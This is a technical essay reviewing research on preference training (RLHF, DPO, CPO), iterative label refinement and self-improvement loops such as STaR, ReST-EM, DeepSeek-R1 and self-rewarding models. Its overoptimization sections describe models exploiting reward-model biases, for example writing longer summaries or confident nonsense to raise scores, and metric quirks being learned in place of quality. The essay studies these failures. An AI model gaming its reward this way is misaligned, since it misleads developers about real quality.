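Preference training can make a model's outputs much better than the references it was first trained on if the judge is good enough. The clearest evidence comes from summaries of Reddit posts. Translation also shows large gains, but most of the judgments there came from metrics rather than people. When both the references and the comparisons are unreliable, direct preference optimization barely helps, and developers gain more by using the comparisons to repair the references.

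### Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts, with the short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that posters had added as the references. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, about 123,000 in all.

The training followed the steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. To train the reward model, labelers made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of the same post, some written by models and some by the post's author.

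Labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. For a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. Preference training had made the summaries longer, and adjusting for length reduced the larger model's figure to about 65%.

Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. The references scored 7 for overall quality 23% of the time, the larger SFT model 20%, and the preference-trained model of the same size 45%. SFT therefore brought the model roughly to the level of its references, as expected from imitation. Preference training improved coverage of the post the most. In one post, a man asks for tips before a date at the beach. His own summary leaves out that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there, and the preference-trained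 model's summary includes both.

These references were fairly easy to beat. Forum users wrote them for free, for readers who could look at the whole post. The final ratings also came from the research team's own labelers, whose preferences the reward model had been trained to predict. Still, the labelers' preferences were not unusual. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

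A bigger gap in the evidence is that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect new, carefully written references for comparison. Labelers spent thousands of hours producing the preference data. The experiment shows that this data improved on the existing references, but not that producing it was a better use of those hours than writing good summaries would have been.

### Training directly on preference pairs

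Reinforcement learning requires a separate reward model and a steady supply of new outputs to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid both. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high reward with little drift. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drift. Training should maximize

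$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The model that does this best has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the starting model's probabilities, raises those of outputs with high rewards, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

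$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

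Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.8, so the model already fits the label fairly well. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is only 0.53, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from where it started.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the same Reddit data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO model's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the original SFT model. DPO's advantage over reinforcement learning may not be general, since Swamy and colleagues later got better Reddit summaries from the two-step method than from direct training.

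GPT-4's ratings may also overstate the benefits of preference training. In a small check, human raters preferred the SFT model's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 43% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them only 32% of the time.

Preference training on one kind of text may not be enough for a model to do well on another. When the Reddit-trained models summarized CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the references only 36% of the time, and the reinforcement learning model's only 26%. Stiennon and colleagues got better results, with their larger Reddit model nearly matching a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news references.

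### Using the reference as a bad example

DPO has to run two models on every pair, the one in training and the starting model. Xu and colleagues removed the second one to make contrastive preference optimization (CPO). If the starting model gave every output the same probability, the two $\pi_0$ terms would cancel and leave

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

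To justify the simpler loss, they assume an ideal starting model that always writes the preferred translation, and prove that this loss is then an upper bound on the DPO loss, apart from a constant. The argument is shaky because such a model gives the rejected translation zero probability, which makes the original DPO loss infinite. The case for CPO therefore has to rest on its results.

The shortened loss has a weakness of its own, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the preferred translation falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss improves, but the model is now half as likely to write the good translation. CPO prevents this by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation:

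$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

For each FLORES sentence, Xu and colleagues built a training pair from three texts: the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. They averaged the scores from KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, labeled the highest-scoring text as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the third. The human reference could therefore be preferred or rejected. They report that references make up 17% to 27% of the preference data, depending on the language, which presumably counts only the preferred texts.

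The English "references" in FLORES are the original sentences, so some triplets may have taught the model to reject a correct original that did not match a faulty translation of it.

ALMA had already been through SFT on human translations. The table shows what further training on the preference data did to its translations out of English:

| Further training | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
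| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 |

CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score from slightly below that of the human references (83.47) to more than two points above it. DPO and SFT on the preferred translations both lowered ALMA's score slightly. All three methods used the same data, so better texts to imitate cannot explain the gain.

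The SFT term seems to matter more than leaving out the starting model. When Xu and colleagues added that term to ordinary DPO, translation clearly improved in both directions. Leaving out the starting model mainly saves memory and time.

The rejected translations also had to be good. In one test, the researchers replaced them with garbled copies of the preferred translation, made by deleting and swapping words at random. The KIWI-XXL score then reached only 83.13. A model that already translates well learns little from avoiding nonsense, but it can learn from a fluent translation with one omission, because it might make that mistake itself. A slightly flawed human reference can therefore be a useful rejected output even when it would be a poor text to imitate.

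### Whether the translations really improved

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs and to grade the result, so CPO could have taught ALMA to score higher on these metrics without translating better. When they rebuilt the pairs with KIWI-XXL alone, the XCOMET score rose almost as much (to 93.97) as when they used XCOMET to choose the pairs (94.09). But the two metrics are closely related and may share biases. BLEURT, a more independent metric, rose from 75.02 to 76.04.

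They also argue that metric bias can't be easy to exploit, because SFT and DPO failed to raise the scores with the same data. This defense is weak because a method that fits its training pairs better will also pick up more of any bias from the metric used to choose them.

The fall in BLEU is hard to interpret, because it could mean worse translations or merely different wording.

Human ratings are better evidence, but they cover only Chinese to English. Four bilingual speakers scored 400 pairs of translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 after CPO. They scored the CPO version higher on 37.5% of sentences and lower on 22.2%, with the rest tied. This is a real improvement, but nobody rated translations out of English, where the average gain in KIWI-XXL was more than three times as large as into English.

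*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza et al., 2024) later compared the CPO model with other systems. One professional linguist per language pair scored translations of 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 100. From English to German, the CPO model got 85.0 and GPT-4 got 88.0, which is not a significant difference. From Chinese to English, the CPO model got 66.0, GPT-4 got 79.1, and TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model about half the CPO model's size, got 68.7.

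These scores count against the claim that the CPO model matches or exceeds GPT-4, at least for Chinese. They don't contradict the earlier human ratings, which compared the CPO model only with its own earlier version. On XCOMET, the CPO model and GPT-4 were less than a point apart in translation into English. However, each language had only one linguist, and the Chinese linguist marked up to a quarter of the source sentences as problematic.

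Agrawal and colleagues also measured how well metrics could pick the linguists' favorite among the five translations of each text. The best metric overall, an average of two versions of XCOMET, picked a top-rated translation 47% of the time for German and 49% for Chinese to English. Because the linguists often gave several translations the top score, picking at random would have succeeded about 26% and 39% of the time. A metric this weak can still be useful over thousands of pairs if its mistakes are random, but the model learns the mistakes if they are systematic.

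The same researchers used this combined metric to build a new set of 18,000 preference pairs without any human references. Up to six systems translated each text, and the highest- and lowest-scoring translations became the pair. Here are the results for TowerInstruct-7B, translating out of English:

| Further training | XCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.32 | 1.78 |
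| SFT on preferred translations | 85.11 | 1.92 |
| DPO | 86.14 | 1.44 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 86.37 | 1.58 |
| CPO | 86.43 | 1.59 |

Again, CPO helped but SFT on the preferred translations didn't. CPO's XCOMET gain of 1.11 points was close to ALMA's 1.29. This time DPO also worked without the SFT term. MetricX scores agreed with XCOMET's, and because MetricX wasn't used to choose the pairs, it is less likely that the model had merely learned XCOMET's quirks.

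Agreement between metrics is still no proof of quality, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's much lower human rankings at WMT25 showed.

### Overoptimization

A judge's rare mistakes can become common in the trained model. Suppose a starting model writes good answers 60% of the time, poor ones 39%, and confident nonsense 1%. The reward model gives good answers 2 points and poor ones 0, both reasonable, but mistakenly gives the nonsense 5. The formula for the best model under the penalty then gives:

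| Penalty $\beta$ | Good | Poor | Nonsense | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 76% | 18% | 6% | 1.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 6% | 24% | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 4.60 |

With a strong penalty, training works as intended. As the penalty weakens, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. A developer who looked only at the reward would therefore choose the setting in the last row.

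Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare each model's summaries with the references. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the labelers' ratings fell while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

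The final reward model in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" still had at least one bias that training could exploit. When labelers made small edits that improved summaries, the reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, about as often as other people did (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A model trained against this reward model can therefore raise its score by writing longer summaries than people want.

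DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overfit in the same way. A mislabeled pair pushes the model towards the worse output, and only $\beta$ limits how far the model moves.

### Repairing the references instead

Ye and colleagues asked what happens when neither the references nor the comparisons are reliable. As in weak-to-strong experiments, they used a small model in place of a person. They trained it on correct answers to half of the prompts, then had it write the references for the other half. They trained a second small model to compare answers, using pairs that each contained a correct answer and one from a half-trained version of the first model. They then trained a larger model on the first model's references and the second model's comparisons.

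The tasks were school maths, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The models had from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. After SFT, the large model was more accurate than the references it had learned from, but far less accurate than it would have been if trained on correct ones. Preference training was supposed to close this gap.

DPO hardly improved the model and sometimes made it worse. Unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem, because DPO did improve the maths model when the researchers replaced the judge with one that knew the correct answers. Discarding doubtful comparisons also helped. Ye and colleagues report that after one round of DPO on maths, the model scored 32% when trained on all the comparisons and 36% when trained on only the 15% that the judge was most confident about.

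With a small penalty weight $\beta$, the model overoptimized and lost accuracy. A large $\beta$ prevented this but kept the model close to the SFT model it started from, which had learned the references' mistakes. With good comparisons, the researchers could use a small $\beta$ and let the model move as far from the SFT model as necessary.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to change the training data. Each round has five steps:

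1. Split the references into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half that it did not see.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing reference.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in the reference's place. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

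The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in references it has trained on. Its answers to prompts from the other half are more likely to differ from the references and to be better. Because the final model starts again from the pretrained model, it doesn't inherit errors from earlier rounds, and no penalty keeps it close to a flawed starting point.

The dataset can improve even if the judge isn't very accurate. Suppose the new answers would correct 20 wrong references and replace 10 right ones with wrong answers. A judge that is right 60% of the time would accept 12 of the corrections and 4 of the wrong answers, for a net gain of 8 correct answers.

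Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings. On maths, the references' accuracy rose steadily from round to round. When the judge was given the correct answers, the refined references were nearly as accurate as a model fine-tuned on correct references, and sometimes more accurate.

The comparisons were essential, because the model got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of references in each round without having a judge compare the answers. This is surprising, since the new answers came from models that were more accurate than their references, so random replacement should have improved the data at first. The researchers suggest the cause was model collapse, in which a model degrades after training on its own unfiltered output, but they did not establish this.

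Ye and colleagues also tried the method with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each. In other surveys, workers compared two answers in 30 to 60 seconds. To screen out careless workers, the researchers added easy test questions, such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". They collected 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, trained a 70-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

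DPO helped this time, though refinement again improved the model more. With a small $\beta$, DPO improved the model quickly and then stalled, while with a large $\beta$ it improved the model slowly. This pattern resembled the one in the simulations with bad references and good comparisons, which suggests that the workers could recognise a better answer even in a hurry. In both rounds, for more than 20% of the prompts, they were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the person's.

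The human test of DPO was not entirely even, because the researchers collected DPO comparisons for outputs from models trained with $\beta = 0.1$ and reused them for the other values. They also did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Adding an SFT term helped DPO in translation, so a version with that term might have done better here. The experiment is good evidence that repairing references can help more than DPO when supervision is weak, but it doesn't show that the same is true for every form of preference training.

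### Judges who accept wrong answers

Judging code is harder than comparing two short answers to everyday questions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition does not hold. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written assertions about what short functions should return, and the programmers judged whether each one was correct.

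One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. An incorrect assertion required [1, 1], with the repeated 1 from the first list, so the correct result failed. The assertion looks plausible unless the reader thinks about repeats.

The programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. A model's written explanation did not improve their accuracy overall. Poor explanations made them more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99), and less accurate than good explanations did.

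If half of a batch of assertions were correct and a developer kept only those that programmers like these approved, about 59% of the kept assertions would be correct. That is an improvement of about nine percentage points, and it would take a lot of expert time. Asking the programmers how confident they are would not help much either. This is a problem for label refinement, which uses the judge's confidence to decide which references to replace first.

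Kaufman and colleagues did not train a model on these judgments, but a reward model trained on approvals like these would learn to score a plausible but incorrect assertion nearly as high as a correct one. Their programmers saw one assertion at a time, and seeing two side by side might have drawn attention to the difference between them. However, the functions were short and came with documentation, so longer programs would probably be harder to judge.

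### When the first answers are already strong

Preference training may help most when the SFT data is poor. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this using models for both the reference answers and the preference labels. They took user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5. They trained one version of each model with SFT on those answers. They trained another with SFT on a tenth of them, then DPO on the remaining prompts, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two answers.

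Preference training on GPT-4's feedback greatly improved most of the models, raising some models' win rates against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to the same requests did as well or better. Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on its answers contributed little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude wrote the answers and gave the feedback.

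This was a favorable test for preference training, because the model that supplied the feedback also judged the final answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the trained models had few excellent answers to choose from. In a toy version with 100 possible answers, a teacher's typical answer ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between its own answers improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because the student almost never produced answers as good as the teacher's.

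The weak references in this experiment came from GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't carry over directly to human-written ones. People usually find judging much less work than writing, whereas GPT-4 can write an answer about as easily as it can compare two. Sharma and colleagues also point out that annotators may not bother to write the long, detailed answers they would prefer to read. In that case, preference training can add a lot, because the labels reflect a higher standard than the references. To find out how much of its benefit comes from this gap, researchers would need to run the comparison that was too expensive in 2020, in which annotators spend as many hours writing careful references as judging outputs.

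## Experiments with self-improvement

In self-improvement, a model writes its own training answers and a verifier or judge decides which ones to use, so the standard of those answers depends on the verifier or judge instead of on the people who wrote the references. In maths and code, where a verifier can check answers, models trained this way have outperformed models trained on human solutions. Models that judge their own answers have also improved at answering general requests, though part of that gain may come from longer answers. Methods that score a model's outputs against human references still pull the model towards those references, although such methods seem to offer a way to surpass them.

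### Learning from answers that a verifier accepts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the basic loop in *STaR*. It needs many questions with known final answers, but only about ten worked solutions:

1. Show the model the worked solutions and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on what is left.
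4. Repeat with the new model as the writer until accuracy stops rising.

The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

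They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It correctly answered 72.5% of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. It began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and after 16 rounds it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found that hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Their version of the loop, ReST-EM, samples more attempts instead of using hints. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The researchers used known answers and unit tests to pick out the correct solutions, and kept at most ten per problem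 so that easy problems would not dominate.

Accuracy on new maths problems rose by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.34 for the larger one. On programming problems, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Both models did better after training on their own solutions than after training on the human ones.

This first comparison favoured the model-written solutions, because each problem had up to ten of them but usually only one human-written solution. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the larger model on one solution to each of about 5,000 maths problems, comparing human-written solutions with the model's own. The model-written solutions still worked better, and they also worked better for training the smaller PaLM 2 model, which had not written them. Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions are closer to what a model would write anyway, which fits the later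 finding by Ren and colleagues that familiar wording is easier to learn from.

Repeating the loop helped in maths. The larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, but only 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. In programming, the model kept improving on the training problems in the second round but got worse on new ones. Singh and colleagues blame overfitting, since the programming set was less than a third of the size of the maths set.

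### Reinforcement learning without human solutions

STaR and ReST-EM throw away wrong answers, but reinforcement learning can also use them by making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model without SFT. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from discovering better ones.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules gave each answer a reward $r_i$ for being correct and for following a set format. Known answers settled the maths questions and test cases settled the code. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each reward with the others for the same question:

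$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format. Each correct answer then has $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $A_i = -0.58$. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, just as in STaR.

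R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A vote among several of its answers reached 86.7%, and both results were well above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its own steps, often using the word "wait", though DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this.

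The solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since the reward covered only the answer and the format. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1. It began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. More SFT and reinforcement learning followed, including training on general requests. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at three stages:

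| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
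| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

The third column of scores is the fairest comparison with R1-Zero, because by that point both models had been through one long stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was ahead in maths and science, as one would expect if human-style examples had held R1 back. But R1 was ahead in programming contests, and DeepSeek reports that the language reward slightly lowered R1's scores, which could explain part of its deficit in maths and science. The results therefore only weakly support DeepSeek's suspicion about human reasoning. They do show that a model can learn to solve hard problems without human solutions in post-training, and that it needs some other supervision to become pleasant to use.

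People still supplied the questions and correct answers used to train R1-Zero, and its pretraining text contained a lot of human-written maths and code. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### How much a verifier's mistakes matter

When problems are hard, most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong, even if it rarely errs. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 71% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 2% of the time, that share falls to 17%. The model's training data is therefore likely to be worst on hard problems, where it has the most to learn.

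*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) measures the effect of such mistakes. It uses the same kind of loop for code, with a check that runs each program and accepts or rejects it. With a strict check, the model kept improving from round to round and, on all 25 held-out tasks, outperformed a model trained by SFT. The gain rose roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that were correct, which the experiments varied from 25% to 100%. Eight attempts per task with the strict check produced a better model than 32 attempts with a looser one. Developers choosing between more samples and better tests should therefore usually improve the tests first.

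Tests for code can also be too strict, as the audits of SWE-bench showed. In this kind of loop, rejecting a correct program removes only one training example, as long as the model can produce others. The damage is greater if the test always rejects the same kind of solution, because the model will gradually stop writing it.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more consistently. They often investigate this by measuring pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%.

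A model might solve each of ten problems 30% of the time before training, then always solve six of them and never solve the rest afterward. Its pass@1 would double to 60%, but its pass@16 would fall from 99.7% to 60% because it could no longer solve the other four.

ReST-EM did not cause such a loss. Singh and colleagues found that the trained model had a higher pass@K than the original at every K they tried on both maths and programming, although the gap was usually widest for a single attempt. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers also rose, from 44.02% to 48.82% on the maths problems. These results fit a mixture of both effects, since most of the gain was in reliability but the trained model also solved some problems that the original missed in the same number of attempts.

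Later studies of reinforcement learning reached conflicting conclusions. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that pretrained models overtook versions trained with reinforcement learning when both had many attempts, which suggests that the training had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Nvidia researchers replied that year that much longer training on more varied tasks could produce solutions that the original model did not find at any number of attempts tested.

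The line between ability and reliability is blurry in practice. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody could use that ability. GPT-J's progress in addition, from almost no correct sums to nearly nine in ten, is hard to describe as only a gain in reliability. A developer choosing between self-improvement and human references can more usefully ask whether the model ever solves the problem in a realistic number of samples. If it doesn't, a human solution can supply something that self-improvement can't.

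*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence less trustworthy while improving its accuracy. A likely reason is that the filter keeps only successful reasoning, so the model sees no examples in which it should have been unsure.

### Training on unfiltered outputs

A model that trains on its own outputs without any selection should not change on average, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data, and here it already does. Finkelstein and colleagues' translation experiment roughly matched this expectation, with no change in Japanese and a slightly lower score in German.

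Suppose a model gives a good but unusual translation a probability of 1%, and a developer samples 100 of the model's outputs to train a new one. There is a 37% chance that the translation won't appear among them. If it doesn't, a new model that fits those outputs exactly will never write it, and neither will any model trained on the new model's outputs. Over many rounds, rare outputs disappear and the model's writing becomes more uniform. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse.

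Filtering removes wrong answers, but the training data can still lose unusual correct solutions. ReST-EM limits this loss by keeping several solutions per problem and fine-tuning the original pretrained model in every round. When Singh and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's model, the model did about as well on APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, which it had not been trained on.

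Training a model on its own unfiltered outputs doesn't always do harm. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had models write solutions to programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions, including the incorrect ones. They report that this substantially raised the scores of six models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. They used no tests, stronger model or human solutions.

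The sampling settings probably explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the temperature and cut off the least likely tokens, so the outputs differed from the model's own distribution. Training on them taught the model to avoid tokens it had previously sampled by chance, and one such token can make a program fail. The effect is similar to sharpening a model by lowering its temperature, except that the change becomes part of the model. The gain therefore doesn't contradict model collapse, which builds up over repeated rounds of training.

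Some methods fall between filtering and no filtering. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that uses the model's own confidence as the reward, without checking its outputs against correct answers. This can work when the model is usually right, but a model that is confidently wrong will become more confident in its errors.

### When the model is its own judge

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer for a verifier to check. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model score its own answers instead. The paper argued that human preferences, or a fixed reward model trained on them, would eventually limit how good a model could get, whereas a model that scores its own answers could get better at scoring as it improved.

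They started with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people had also ranked several answers to the same request. To create examples of good judging, they had an early version of the model score the ranked answers out of 5 and explain each score. They kept 1,630 evaluations that put the answers in the same order as people had. They then trained the first model on both the human-written answers and the evaluations.

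In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new request and scored each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair for DPO. Training only on the high-scoring answers did not help. SFT on preferred translations had similarly failed, while preference training had succeeded.

| Measure | First model | After one round | After two rounds |
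|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 rated the model as clearly better at answering general requests. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their votes showed the same trend. But the answers more than doubled in length, and both people and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. Without a comparison at equal length, we cannot tell how much of the improvement was in content.

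Self-improvement helped the judge much less than it helped the answers. The model initially agreed with people only 65.1% of the time. Training it on evaluations filtered using people's rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-improvement added only three more points. Some other measures of judging levelled off or fell in the last round. Most of the judge's skill therefore came from human preferences, which Yuan and colleagues wanted to move beyond.

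The scoring instructions also favored a certain style, because an answer could earn its fourth point only if it was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A good human-written answer in a personal voice might not qualify, so using this judge to compare references with model outputs would give a biased result.

Mathematics and reasoning improved least, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to how few of the Open Assistant requests involved such tasks. Another likely cause is that the model judges its own answers, and a model that can't solve a problem often won't notice that its solution is wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

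### Why translation and summaries are harder

Translations and summaries have no verifier, so a self-improvement loop for them has to rely on a judge and risks overoptimization. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for maths and code because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It had no alternative for general requests, so it used a reward model for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. It reports that more steps with this reward could lead to the same exploitation.

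A short run with a judge can still improve a model a lot. R1's score on general requests rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in that final stage, though a model also did the scoring. In Finkelstein and colleagues' Japanese translation experiment, using a metric to select from a model's own outputs helped. But Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained on metric scores, ranked much lower in human evaluation than on automatic metrics.

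Developers' options when progress stops also depend on the task. In code, engineers can write more tests and check that they work. In translation, they need a better judge, and confirming that it is better requires people who can recognise small errors in good translations. DeepSeek concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning could surpass people on any task with a reliable verifier, but that tasks such as writing remained an open problem. For those tasks, it used human annotation to create training data and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

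### Methods that keep the human reference as the target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The method needs no judge, because it assumes that the reference is always better than the model's output. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt, and a new model learns to prefer the reference $y$. The loss has the same form as DPO's:

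$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves in each round. The new model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training stops when the model's outputs have the same distribution as the references, so it can't go beyond them even though the model competes against ever stronger versions of itself. At that point, $y$ and $y'$ are random draws from the same source, so the expression inside $\sigma$ averages zero whatever the new model does. The loss is convex, so its average can't be lower than its value at zero (0.69). The current model already achieves that value, so no change to the model can reduce the loss.

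The proof also describes each step on the way there. Write $p$ for the distribution of the references. Under ideal conditions,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

In the earlier example, 70% of translators render *Il pleut* as "It is raining" and 30% as "It is snowing". With $\lambda = 2$, a model that starts at 50% accuracy improves to 60%, 65% and 68% over three rounds of SPIN, while one that starts at 90% falls to 82%, 77% and 73%. SPIN therefore harms a model that is already better than its references. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human references limits the performance SPIN can reach.

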